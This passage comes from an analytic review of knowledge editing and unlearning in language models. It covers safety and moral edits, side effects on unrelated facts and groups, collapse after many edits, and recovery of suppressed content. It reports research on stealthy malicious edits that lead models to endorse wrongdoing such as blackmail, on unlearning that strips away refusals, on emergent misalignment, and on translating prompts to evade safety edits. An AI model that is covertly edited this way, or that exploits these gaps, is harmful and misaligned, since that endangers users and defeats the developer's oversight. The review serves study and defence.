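This can happen partly because neither loss penalises gibberish in response to a different harmful prompt. The edit loss rewards a fluent refusal of one harmful prompt, and the constraint loss preserves the response to one ordinary question.

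Dong and colleagues then varied the strength of the edit, using five learning rates and between 1 and 15 steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe responses and more repetition. On Mistral, the highest learning rates removed nearly all the unsafe responses but made the text highly repetitive, while low ones reduced unsafe responses only up to a point. Qwen2-7B again showed no such trade-off with DINM, but it did with FT-M, which fine-tunes one layer on the safe response.

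They therefore counted both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures, and chose the settings that gave each model the fewest failures. The best number of DINM steps ranged from 2 for Mistral to 14 for Llama2-7B. Even tuned settings did not always work as well on a different set of prompts. A developer can't assume that settings that worked on one model will work on another, and a low toxicity score won't show that they have failed.

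### Several edits to the same model

Developers would usually want to remove more than one kind of harmful output. Dong and colleagues edited each model for ten harmful prompts, one at a time, without resetting it between edits. After each edit, they tested the model on all ten prompts. If the edits worked well together, the number of failures should have fallen steadily.

They did so only for Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became much more repetitive. Ministral-8B stayed coherent, but the edits interfered with each other and unsafe responses increased. Qwen2-7B, the most robust model in the earlier test, got worse after more than eight edits. By comparison, MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch.

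The experiment used one random order and only ten prompts, so the exact figure of eight edits means little. A developer may also need few edits, since the effect of one can spread to other categories. But SafeEdit alone has nine categories, and one edit for each would take a developer past the point at which Qwen2-7B started to decline.

### Less protection in some languages

Dong and colleagues also translated 100 harmful prompts from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. They asked whether an edit made in one of these languages works in that language, and whether an edit made in English carries over to the others.

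The best combination was Qwen2-7B with DINM. An English edit reduced unsafe responses from 84 to 7 out of 100 in English and from 86 to 3 in Chinese, while a Chinese edit reduced those in Chinese to 5. FT-M did much worse on the same model. An English edit left 31 unsafe responses in English and 41 in Chinese, and a Chinese edit left 82 in Chinese, only slightly fewer than the 86 before editing.

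DINM worked substantially less well on the other models than on Qwen2-7B, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral less safe in some languages. Edits made in English mostly failed to carry over to other languages. The tests used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the classifier, which agreed with human judges at least 95% of the time. The researchers made that comparison only in English and Chinese, so the results for Bengali and Hindi are less certain.

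Speakers of some languages therefore get less protection from the same edit. A developer might edit a model in English, test it in English and announce that it is now safe. Despite this assurance, a Bengali speaker may still receive the abuse that the developer removed for English speakers. If the harmful output is dangerous know-how, the gap affects everyone, because an attacker can translate the request. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks succeeded more often when harmful prompts were translated into less well-resourced languages.

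An edit that protects English speakers takes nothing away from Bengali speakers if it leaves the Bengali output alone, and it would be odd to withhold it from the people it helps. But an edit can also make another language less safe, as happened with Ministral. A misleading announcement also does harm by itself, because it gives users false confidence and the developer less reason to do the remaining work. It would be fairer to test the edited model in every language it supports and publish the failures for each.

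Fixing the gap with more edits may not be possible yet. Dong and colleagues think detoxifying a model separately in every language is infeasible at scale. Their experiment on successive edits suggests another obstacle, because nine languages would need at least nine edits.

### Editing conduct

Some researchers have applied editing directly to conduct and moral judgement. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reuses the notation for editing facts, (s, r, o → o*). In a behaviour edit, s is a situation and o is what the model says it would do. In a judgement edit, s is an action and o is the verdict on it, such as "wrong".

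Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, in three tiers. The lowest tier tests whether a model recognises everyday social norms. The middle tier tests moral judgements in fairly clear cases, and the highest covers what the model would do in dilemmas where the right answer is less obvious. The researchers edited models in both "benevolent" and "malicious" directions. In one example, a security guard who sees someone shoplifting either calls the authorities or blackmails the thief.

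On open-weight models, ROME and FT-M were highly effective at producing both benevolent and malicious behaviour. The researchers couldn't change the weights of proprietary models, so they used prompts to steer the models' behaviour instead, which is not strictly editing. This worked much better for benevolent behaviour than for malicious behaviour. Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted malicious instructions better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that those models would resist a change to their weights.

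Huang and colleagues also tested the model on other scenarios after a single edit and found that the edit could shift its moral answers across the benchmark. Answers about justice and virtue shifted most, while answers about duties and rules (deontology) shifted less. They present this broad effect as both a capability and a danger of the method, but their own definition of the task requires an edited model to answer everything outside the edit as it did before. By that definition, an edit that changes a model's answers to unrelated moral questions has failed, even if someone likes the new answers.

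Tests of general ability would probably miss such a shift. An extended version of the paper, *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), reports that malicious ROME edits to Llama3-8B lowered its score on a set of yes-or-no knowledge questions from 62.20% to 61.76%, and its score on a test of reasoning about sentences from 85.20% to 84.56%. The paper describes this as showing minor side effects and a high degree of stealth.

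### Editing moral judgements

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested whether a new moral judgement edited into a model persists when the prompt is reworded. Their dataset has more than 1,200 edits, divided among four approaches to ethics: deontology, care ethics (which stresses relationships and people's needs), virtue ethics and utilitarianism. GPT-4 generated the actions, the judgements and the test prompts. Each edit replaces a conventional judgement with an unusual one, so that cheating on an exam, for example, illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

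They then reworded the prompts in two ways. One set describes the action differently, and the other keeps the action and changes the verb that links it to the judgement. These are the average scores on GPT-2 XL for 300 specific actions in each approach, where 1 means that the edited model's top prediction always matched the new judgement:

| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
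|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA (small trained add-on) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC (separate model and memory) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE (examples in the prompt) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME works perfectly on the original wording but fails about three times in four when the action is reworded, probably for the same reason that it was unsuitable for slurs. Ripa and Davies used the description of the action as the subject, so a new description gives ROME a different key. Questions about Velling usually contain her name however people phrase them, but an action has no such name. A larger model helped only somewhat. On a smaller set of broad actions, ROME scored 0.47 on reworded actions with Llama-2-7b and 0.30 with GPT-2 XL.

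A model that links "cheating on an exam" to creativity, but still links other descriptions of cheating to dishonesty, has learned a new ending for one sentence rather than a new moral view. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral reasoning may be spread more widely through the weights than factual knowledge is, because LoRA did so well. This is possible, but ROME's dependence on the wording of the subject explains much of its poor result even if moral reasoning is no more widely spread.

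CounterMoral found that moral edits had almost no effect on judgements about other actions, which seems to contradict the broad shifts in BehaviorBench. But the two studies measured different things. For CounterMoral, Ripa and Davies measured changes in the probability of particular words after similar prompts, a test they describe as limited. For BehaviorBench, Huang and colleagues looked at the models' answers to whole scenarios. This is closer to what a user would notice, so for now it seems safer to assume that a moral edit can affect other judgements.

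### Whether these edits correct anything

A statement of what a model would do as a security guard describes a choice, so it is not true or false in the way that the claim about Velling is. Editing it can make the model's conduct better or worse but doesn't correct a factual error, even though the notation makes all these edits look alike.

Many of the edits in CounterMoral also replace one reasonable description with another. One changes the benefit of funding wildlife conservation from protecting biodiversity to protecting tourism. Another changes what confessing to a mistake demonstrates from accountability to self-incrimination. Conservation can protect both biodiversity and tourism, and a confession can be both honest and incriminating, so these edits change which consideration the model mentions but not the facts. A single edit of this kind may be harmless, but with thousands an editor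 could train a model to answer every question about conservation in terms of money without making it say anything false.

Ripa and Davies deliberately chose unconventional judgements as a hard test. They reason that if editing can move a model away from its usual moral answers, it should also be able to make the changes people would want. This supports the claim that editing can control a model's moral answers, but it doesn't show that any edited model judged better afterwards, which their dataset wasn't built to test.

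One can fairly object to drawing the line between facts and morals too sharply. Blackmailing a shoplifter for personal gain is wrong, and almost no one who thinks about it will disagree. If a model recommends blackmail, it makes sense to call the edit that stops it a correction. Unlike in Velling's case, the editor has to appeal to argument and wide agreement instead of a record, but these can still be very good grounds.

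They are much weaker for the dilemmas in BehaviorBench's highest tier. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* includes one about a doctor whose terminally ill patient can no longer speak, and whose family asks for the patient's suffering to end. The dataset labels refusing euthanasia "good" and performing it "bad". Many people agree, particularly when the patient can't consent, but others don't, and the law on euthanasia differs between countries. A "benevolent" edit here means an edit towards the label, and the benchmark's "moral accuracy" means agreement with the label. Calling the edited model more accurate hides that somebody has taken a side on a disputed question.

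LoRA is one way to avoid imposing that side on everyone. Its add-on stays separate from the original weights, and Ripa and Davies point out that a developer can swap one add-on for another while the model is in use. A hospital could then run a model with its own rules on end-of-life care without changing the copy that other people use. An add-on seems a better place for a disputed judgement than the shared weights, as long as the doctors know which one is running.

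## Unwanted changes caused by an edit

An edit can produce the right answer about its target every time and still leave the model worse than before. The unwanted changes fall into four kinds:

- Consequences fail to follow. The model no longer outputs that a court convicted Nora Velling, but it still supplies details of her prison sentence.
- Unrelated facts shift, because the same weights help to produce many different answers.
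- General abilities such as arithmetic and reading decline, usually after many edits have added up.
- Values or conduct change, as when removing one kind of refusal weakens others.

An edit has changed too little when consequences are missing, and too much in the other three cases. Trying to make an edit spread further makes those three cases more likely.

### Consequences that fail to follow

A ripple effect is a change in other facts that follows, or should follow, from editing one fact. If no court convicted Velling, she never went to prison for fraud, and a list of convicted accountants shouldn't include her. ROME's formula only makes one new answer probable after one kind of sentence, so any wider effect depends on how the model happens to use the same weights elsewhere.

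Hase and colleagues measured this on small models that judged claims to be true or false. They used pairs of claims in which the first implies the second, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When a model wrongly rejected the first claim, they corrected that judgment and then checked the second. Their own editor corrected the first judgment every time and raised the model's accuracy on the second claim from 58.3% to 75.5%. After ten corrections in a row, the best method still fixed the first judgments, but the model judged only 61.3% of the implied claims correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

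The models were inconsistent even before editing. A model that treats "a viper has a brain" as false should also treat "a viper is a vertebrate" as false, but the unedited models followed this kind of rule only 16.5% of the time. It is a lot to expect an editing method to carry a correction through to all its consequences when the model never connected them properly.

### What the model should output instead

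Even an editor with perfect control would need to know what an edit implies, which is often unclear. "No offence" fits several stories about Velling. She may have been a witness, a jury may have acquitted her, or an appeal court may have overturned her conviction. She has no fraud conviction in any of these stories, but the edit doesn't settle whether she ever stood trial, whether her professional body expelled her, or who committed the fraud. If the model also contains the claim that the court convicted two people, the edit leaves either a wrong number or an unnamed second fraudster.

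The standard rule for revising beliefs in philosophy and statistics is to discard the possibilities that new information excludes and scale up the others in proportion. Suppose the model's training text makes it 90% probable that a court convicted Velling, 6% that a jury acquitted her, 3% that she was only a witness, and 1% that she had nothing to do with the case. Removing the conviction leaves 10%, so each remaining probability is divided by 0.1. The model should now give a 60% probability to an acquittal and only 30% to the truth, which is that she was a witness.

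So a perfectly rational model could deny that Velling was convicted of fraud but say that she had probably stood trial for it. That is also false, and nearly as damaging to an accountant. The careless blogs that invented the conviction also invented the trial, and the edit contradicted only the conviction, so the rule isn't at fault.

It would help to add the fact that Velling gave evidence for the prosecution, which rules out the acquittal as well as the conviction. In general, stating the truth leaves much less open than only denying a falsehood. But it takes more research, and here it still doesn't identify the fraudster.

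A person who learned that the blogs had got Velling wrong would start to doubt what the blogs said about everyone else at the trial, and perhaps an edited model should too. A locality test would count this doubt as a fault, since it treats the other claims as unrelated to the edit. Anyone who designs such a test has to decide in advance which claims the edit should affect, and for real events that can be a matter of judgement.

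Most tests for unwanted changes check a fixed list of facts that researchers chose beforehand for their logical or semantic link to the edit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, place Cohen and colleagues' 2023 work on ripple effects in this group. Such tests are a sensible way to find out whether obvious consequences follow, but they can't reveal damage to facts that nobody thought to list.

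### Unrelated facts that shift

To look for such damage, Hase and colleagues built what they call belief graphs. They edited a model of about 100 million weights to change its true-or-false answer for one of 10,444 test claims, and recorded which other answers changed. Then they restored the model and repeated this for the next claim. In the graph, each claim is a point, and an arrow from one claim to another means that editing the first changed the answer for the second.

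The graph has 1.88 million arrows, or about 180 per edit. The worst 5% of edits each made at least 211 correct verdicts wrong. On a second set of 8,642 claims, the worst 5% each made at least 2,752 correct verdicts wrong, almost a third of the set. The researchers looked for a pattern in parts of the graph and concluded that whether one claim affected another "appears essentially random".

These figures are alarming, but they come from a model tens or hundreds of times smaller than those people edit now, and from ordinary training methods without ROME's safeguards. Each edit also simply reversed the model's answer, so many taught it something false. The experiment is better evidence that side effects can appear anywhere than it is of their size today.

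In a separate test, a small question-answering model kept 63.5% of its answers to randomly chosen questions after one edit, but only 47.9% of its answers to other questions about the person the edit concerned. In one example, the edit changed an award a scientist had won, and the other question was about where she had studied. An edit to clear Velling may therefore be more likely to change the model's answers about her profession and education than about anyone else's.

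### Popular facts spread more errors

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on four recent models with 2 to 31 billion weights. They built a network of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, in which two facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or thing. They trained a false answer into the model, such as Lyon for the capital of France, and asked about facts up to five links away that the model had previously answered correctly. Across the four models, about 36% of these answers became wrong. In one model with 9 billion weights, an average of about 80% became wrong, and the figure was still 75% for facts five links away.

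A fact counts as popular here if many other facts in the network point to the same answer. In all four models, popular facts were more likely than rare ones to become wrong after a nearby update. Updates to popular facts also tended to spread more errors, although this was clear only on the 9-billion-weight model and noisier on the others. It is a little surprising that popular facts are more fragile once a model has learned them, because earlier research found that models have more trouble learning and keeping rare facts.

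The updates behind these percentages used LoRA training with 150 questions and answers about each false fact, a much heavier intervention than one ROME edit. The scoring also required an exact match, allowing only for known aliases, so a correct answer in an unexpected format would count as an error. For both reasons, a ROME edit should not be expected to spoil a third of the neighbouring facts. A check on 50 unrelated questions did guard against mistaking general collapse for spreading errors.

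An edit about Velling could be risky even though she is obscure, because the finding concerns the popularity of the answer, and "fraud" is a common answer to what someone was convicted of. If the finding extends to convictions, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test, the edit is most likely to affect other people with fraud convictions. The toy calculation for ROME suggested that rare subjects are more likely to be affected. Both could be true, since the calculation concerns the subject rather than the answer.

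An edit about one person or thing can also corrupt a fact about another with a similar name. When two names were at least 80% alike by a standard measure of spelling, the fact about the second became wrong 63.5% of the time. Such pairs made up less than 1% of the total, so similar spelling explains little of the overall damage. But an edit about Nora Velling would still put facts about Norah Welling at risk, because their names are well over 80% alike.

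Zhang and colleagues propose choosing some popular facts and penalising any change in the model's answers to them while it learns the new fact. For the 9-billion-weight model, this cut the average error rate on the tested answers from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting randomly chosen facts instead cut it to 74.7%. They also warn that protecting popular facts first could favour people and places already well represented and leave others with less protection.

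### Edits that affect particular groups

Locality scores are averages, so they can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. To check for this, Halevy and colleagues built a dataset of 3,516 edits to facts about real people. Each edit changes someone's field of work, citizenship, gender, place of birth or native language. These edits are not hostile to any group, and people do change their jobs and citizenship.

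One test asks about other people. Suppose an edit changes the native language of a man named Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The researchers then ask the edited model for Barack Obama's native language and calculate

D = p(English) − p(Dutch)

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. The shift is D after the edit minus D before it. A negative number means that the model now favours the correct answer less. They averaged the shifts by race, region and gender, using labels derived from Wikidata.

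These are the average shifts on GPT-J after citizenship edits. MEND is an editor that uses a second network to compute the weight change. Mitchell and colleagues introduced it in 2021.

| Method | Black | East Asian | Jewish | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| MEND | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| MEMIT | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Using MEND to change one person's citizenship weakened the model's knowledge of East Asian people's citizenship about seven times as much as its knowledge of white people's. By region, the shift was −0.28 for East Asia and −0.20 for Africa, compared with −0.02 for North America. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model conflates citizenship with race, and that its knowledge of North Americans may be more robust because it was trained on more text about them.

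The pattern depends heavily on the method and the property. MEMIT caused almost no harm in this test. When MEND changed places of birth, the model's confidence fell about as much for white subjects (0.15) as for Black (0.13) and Jewish (0.16) subjects. On four newer models edited with MEMIT, most shifts were smaller than 0.01. The paper reports that one of them, a version of Mistral, became less confident for a third of the combinations of race and property, but that count includes drops of any size.

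The paper also reports some results inconsistently. Its discussion says that gender edits reduced confidence in the gender of Asian, Black and other subjects, but its detailed results for GPT-J by race show increases. Two of its tables give opposite signs for some of the regional results with MEMIT. Neither inconsistency affects the MEND result on citizenship.

A second test measures whether a model still gets another property of the same person right after an edit. Before any edit, GPT-J picked the right field of work for 24% of the people tested. After their gender was edited, it did so for 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. Among newer models, the same MEMIT edits cut accuracy by 31 to 33 percentage points on Llama 2 and two versions of Mistral, but by only 6 on the chat version of Llama 2. If a transgender scientist asks a developer to correct her gender, the edited model might no longer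 identify her as a scientist.

For the third test, three annotators compared 252 pairs of short descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They scored each pair 1 if a fault such as sexism was more present in the description written after the edit, −1 if it was more present in the one written before, and 0 if there was no difference. After gender edits, the average score for sexism was 0.509. After citizenship edits, the average was 0.172 for xenophobia and 0.059 for racism. After an edit changed the physicist Arthur Schawlow's gender to female, one description began by calling him "a female cat".

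The edits themselves may not explain all of the rise in sexism. Most of the gender edits turned a man into a woman, and the definition of sexism included dwelling on family life when describing women. A description of a man can hardly show that fault, so the score would rise even if editing only made the model write about a woman. Comparing the edited descriptions with the model's descriptions of women who were not the subject of an edit would separate this effect from the edit's other effects. Models don't normally describe women physicists as cats, though, so some of the rise must come from the edit itself.

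Halevy and colleagues have shown that a neutral edit to a model's information about one person can worsen its output about a group that person doesn't belong to. They haven't shown that this happens with every editing method, or that minorities are always harmed most. A developer can't tell from the overall locality score whether an edit has caused this harm or which groups it has harmed most.

### How many edits a model can take

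Repeated edits can damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited several models one fact at a time, then tested their general knowledge, arithmetic, common sense, reading and safety. Most methods did little harm below about 20 edits. The method based on knowledge neurons caused damage before ten edits, while PMET, a relative of MEMIT, could make hundreds before doing so. The abilities declined at roughly the same rate.

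After 10,000 edits in a row, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters. Writing the same number of facts in one batch with MEMIT did not damage GPT-J in this way. Collecting corrections and making them together may therefore be safer than handling complaints as they arrive, although Velling would have to wait longer for her correction.

When edited with ROME, larger models declined more slowly, but with MEMIT, size seemed to make no difference. Models trained to follow instructions also declined less than the same models without that training. The largest model in the comparison had 12 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the biggest models now in use.

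Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation for the collapse. Any weight matrix W can be written as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term picks out one pattern v in the input, multiplies it by a strength σ, and produces a pattern u in the output. The terms come in order of strength. In LLaMA3-8B, keeping only the strongest terms, which together made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's score on a set of language tests. These terms were also the most sensitive to random disturbance.

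The researchers then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. The model's scores held steady for about ten rounds, fell quickly after that, and had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth. Over the same period, the strongest patterns turned until they were nearly at right angles to their original directions.

Edits that are harmless one at a time can add up to a collapse. Suppose a strong term turns some input into the output (10, 0), and each edit adds (0, 0.5). One edit tilts the output by about 3 degrees, which nobody would notice. Twenty such edits give (10, 10), a tilt of 45 degrees. Real edits don't all push the same way, but a model can still drift far before its scores change. A developer who tested LLaMA3-8B after 1,000 edits and found nothing wrong would have had little warning of the collapse.

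### Technical replies

One reply is regularisation, which means adding a penalty for large changes. A simple version chooses the change Δ that makes

‖(W + Δ)k* − v*‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

as small as possible. The first part measures how far the edited fact is from its wanted value, and the second measures the size of the change. A larger λ gives a gentler edit that is also less likely to work.

AlphaEdit controls the direction of the change, not only its size. If the matrix K₀ contains the keys of the facts that the editor wants to protect, AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ to the weights W such that ΔK₀ = 0. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for every protected fact stays the same. The edit can use only directions that are orthogonal to every protected key, which together form the null space.

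In the earlier two-dimensional example, Velling had the key (1, 0), Norah Welling had (0.8, 0.6), and the innocent dentist had (0, 1). Suppose the editor protects Welling. The only direction that doesn't overlap with her key is (0.6, −0.8). The change that still moves Velling all the way from "fraud" to "no offence" is

Δ = (−1, 1)ᵀ × (0.6, −0.8) / 0.6

It leaves Welling's output unchanged but moves the dentist's from (0, 1) to about (1.33, −0.33), which labels him a fraudster. With thousands of dimensions, the damage should be much smaller. Protecting the dentist as well would prevent it, but in two dimensions that would leave no free direction for Velling's edit. The guarantee covers only the facts in K₀, which AlphaEdit estimates from a sample, according to Zhang and colleagues, so it doesn't extend to people the sample misses.

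With enough protected facts, any change to the weights affects at least some of them slightly, so in practice the restriction can only be approximate, and small errors accumulate. LLaMA3-8B's scores on the language tests fell to almost zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT or a regularised method called RECT. With AlphaEdit, its performance lasted longer but collapsed completely after 8,000 edits.

Zhang and colleagues propose an addition called REVIVE, which they can attach to any of these methods. It expresses each change in terms of the patterns u and v of the original matrix and deletes every part that involves one of the strongest patterns. With REVIVE, the edited models kept on average about 86% of their original performance on the language tests after 10,000 edits. The following figures are for LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 edits from CounterFact, and give the percentage of cases in which the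 model preferred the answer that the editor wanted it to give:

| Model | New fact, reworded | Similar subjects that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1 | 60.2 |

REVIVE makes the edits work much better and keeps the model usable. It is much less effective at protecting similar subjects, whose score still falls from about 90% to about 60%. Someone who tested only general abilities would think the problem was mostly solved, even though Welling and people like her would still be harmed.

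REVIVE extends the number of edits well beyond the few dozen that Li and colleagues considered safe in 2024, so their conclusion that editing suits only small updates may no longer hold for general abilities. But the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion weights, and the comparison didn't include UltraEdit, which is meant for much longer series of edits. For a handful of corrections, damage to neighbouring facts is a bigger worry than collapse, because it can start with the first edit.

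### Changes in conduct

An edit to a model's behavior, rather than its knowledge, can affect how safely it responds to everyone. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) made single ROME edits to Llama-2-7b-chat. After an edit on hate speech, the share of unethical answers to other questions on that topic rose from 24.6% to 53.4%. On other topics it rose only from 35.4% to 38.1%. For some of the milder topics in another dataset, such as business and health, the share stayed the same or fell.

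The inserted answers were harmful replies to harmful questions, so it is misleading for the paper to present this as the effect of adding accurate information to a model. Teaching a model to answer one such question makes it more willing to answer similar ones, which is worrying but not very surprising. The experiment is not evidence that correcting Velling's record would have the same effect.

Other research has found that misconduct can spread much further. In 2025, researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) asked whether machine unlearning could cause something similar. Their motive was practical, since a general chatbot may do well to refuse medical questions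 that a medical chatbot has to answer, and a developer might want to remove only those refusals.

The models in this study unlearned refusals rather than harmful content. Removing refusals to requests labelled "safety" from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model also reduced its refusal rate from 96.5% to 39.5% for bias and from 67% to 10% for cybersecurity. Removing cybersecurity refusals did less damage elsewhere, mainly reducing safety refusals from 94% to 64%.

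The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell only from 59.1 to 58.0. A developer who relied on MMLU would have released a model that had lost most of its defences against biased requests. The drop was small partly because the researchers had used an MMLU limit to decide when to stop training.

The researchers found a likely reason in the model's internal activity. The activity for safety requests overlapped with that for every other area, while the activity for cybersecurity requests overlapped mostly with that for safety, and the damage followed the same pattern. This suggests that a developer could sometimes predict the spread before making the change. Training the model on extra examples of refusals in the other areas fully restored cybersecurity refusals but raised those on bias only to 56.5%.

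The term "emergent misalignment" seems too strong for these results. The study measured refusals, and a model that refuses less isn't necessarily malicious. The study also didn't cover the opposite change, in which a developer removes harmful content and leaves the refusals alone.

The best evidence on neutral edits comes from Li and colleagues, who made ordinary factual edits. They found that even a few dozen could weaken safety somewhat, including in models with safety training. With many methods, safety scores then improved after 100 edits, but this isn't reassuring because it may be pseudo-detoxification, where a model only appears safer because it is badly damaged. A single factual correction seems to pose little risk to a model's behaviour. The risk is much greater when someone edits refusals or moral judgements directly.

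### Who bears the damage

Velling benefits from her edit, but its unwanted changes harm people who didn't ask for it and probably never hear about it. These include people with similar names or the same kind of record, and possibly a whole national or ethnic group. Some of the harm also falls on users, who rely on answers that have changed without notice.

One could reply that the edit is worth its side effects. The false conviction seriously harms a known person, while the side effects of one careful edit are small and mostly affect facts that few people ask about. Some are improvements. In one experiment by Hase and colleagues, a single edit changed about 1.2% of a small model's other verdicts, and its overall accuracy rose slightly. Leaving a model unedited also doesn't make it fair, because an unedited model makes mistakes about people too.

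The reply is correct that some side effects are acceptable, since otherwise nobody could update a model. But it relies on errors about different people cancelling out, which they don't. If an edit makes the model falsely state that a dentist was convicted of fraud, and stops it from making the same false claim about a plumber, the model's accuracy is unchanged, but the dentist has the same complaint that Velling had. The developer caused the new error unintentionally, but it knew that edits can have such effects and didn't check for them.

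The damage may also fall on people who are unlikely to notice it. A list of protected facts is less likely to include someone who rarely appears in the training text, and that person is also less likely to have a lawyer or a newspaper to raise the matter. If developers respond to complaints with further edits, people who don't complain will be left with the side effects of correcting errors about those who do. This seems more unjust than the same number of errors spread at random.

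### Testing before release

In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) list six kinds of evidence that people should provide before claiming to have removed something from a model. Three are efficacy (the target has lost its influence), specificity (unrelated information is unchanged) and utility (the model still works). The other three concern whether the removal withstands attempts at recovery, lasts through later updates and holds throughout the whole system. Xu, Du and colleagues want people to set the pass marks before judging success, and they consider the claim unsupported if any test is missing. They wrote this for unlearning, but it suits factual editing just as well.

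For Velling's edit, a fair set of tests would include:

- questions about the trial, the prison sentence and her career, with answers that someone has checked against the court records;
- questions about people with similar names, other people at the trial, and other people with fraud convictions;
- the same questions about people from different regions and ethnic groups, with separate results for each;
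- written answers as well as single words, since a model can pick the right word and then invent a story around it;
- general ability tests and a separate test of refusals.

The developer should also run each of these tests on the unedited model, because only the difference in results is due to the edit. If a model has already had hundreds of edits, the developer should run the full set again after another edit, even a successful one, because a model can collapse suddenly.

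Testers can't check how an edit affects everyone, because a chatbot can answer questions about millions of people. Even in the small belief graph, testing every edit against every claim took more than 100 million comparisons. Testers have to concentrate on the people an edit is most likely to harm, and add a random sample to catch unexpected changes. The results so far suggest starting with similar names, shared answers and other facts about the same person.

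Evaluating an edit for unwanted changes takes much longer than making it. When Halevy and colleagues experimented on GPT-J, 900 edits took about five minutes, or a third of a second each, while evaluation took about 40 seconds per case, roughly 120 times as long. That is still cheap for a company that trains language models. The main expense is having people check facts, and it grows with every correction.

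How much testing a developer should do depends on whether it can undo a mistake. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep the old weights and restore them the same day if the edit harms someone. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have downloaded, so it should finish testing before it releases the edited model.

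## Whether removed content is gone and hidden edits can be found

Suppose Nora Velling's edit passes every test, and the developer tells her that it has deleted the false conviction from its model. She can't check this. The tests cover the model's answers to one set of questions, and a model can stop giving an answer while most of what produced it is still in the weights. Someone may also have changed a model's answers without telling the people who download it, and a planted falsehood looks just like an ordinary mistake.

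### Suppression and deletion

Deleting content from a model would mean leaving nothing in its weights that makes the content more likely to appear. Suppression makes the content less likely to appear but leaves traces of it in the weights. Users may see no difference between the two until someone tries to recover the content.

A ROME edit changes one matrix in one layer. Hochman and colleagues found that a model can reach most facts by several routes, so such an edit is unlikely to delete a fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) explain why the edit can still change the model's answer. In their account, it leaves the other routes to the old answer open but adds a signal strong enough to outweigh them.

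A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose three routes each add 1 to the model's score for "fraud", and nothing adds to its score for "no offence". The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If these are the only two answers, "fraud" has a probability of about 95%. An edit then changes one route so that it adds nothing to "fraud" and 10 to "no offence". The scores are now 2 and 10, and the probability of "fraud" falls to about 0.03%. Any ordinary test would count this as a success. But the other two routes still add to the score for "fraud", so if something later weakens the new signal from 10 to 1, the probability of "fraud" rises to about 73%.

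Holmov and colleagues found that after a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the signal from the edited layer was 35 times as strong as normal. The attention parts of later layers responded heavily to it, while the later feed-forward parts behaved much as they did before the edit. The edited model gave its new answers an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original model's own answers. A version of LLaMA with 3 billion weights showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

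### Recovering facts after an edit

If an edit only suppresses a fact, it should be possible to bring the fact back. Holmov and colleagues looked for a single set of positions in the edited matrix that they could switch off to undo many different edits. They used 3,000 known edits to find it, then tested it on new edits. Across three models, switching off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the matrix made the model rank its original answer above the edited one in 68% to 82% of the new cases, up from at most 7% before.

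Because the search never used those facts, the old answers almost certainly came from the model's own weights. The new cases involved the same ten kinds of relation, such as a person's native language, so the method might do worse on other kinds. Holmov and colleagues also used the original model to guide their search, and an outsider may not have it. But they cite work from 2025 in which deliberately chosen prompts made edited models give their old answers again, without any change to the weights.

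The method failed on roughly a fifth to a third of the edits. Although a successful recovery proves that content was still in the model, even repeated failures don't prove that it is gone, since another method might recover it. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) makes the same point about tests of machine unlearning, which mostly check for known weaknesses and give little assurance against methods invented later.

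Holmov and colleagues suggest that editors like ROME and MEMIT may only be able to suppress knowledge. This is plausible for those two, the only methods they tested, but less certain for editors that work differently.

How much it matters whether removed content can be recovered depends on who might want it. Someone who makes the effort to recover the accusation against Velling has presumably already heard it, but a stalker who recovers a telephone number, or an attacker who recovers a method for making a pathogen spread, learns something new.

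### Removing information and preventing an answer

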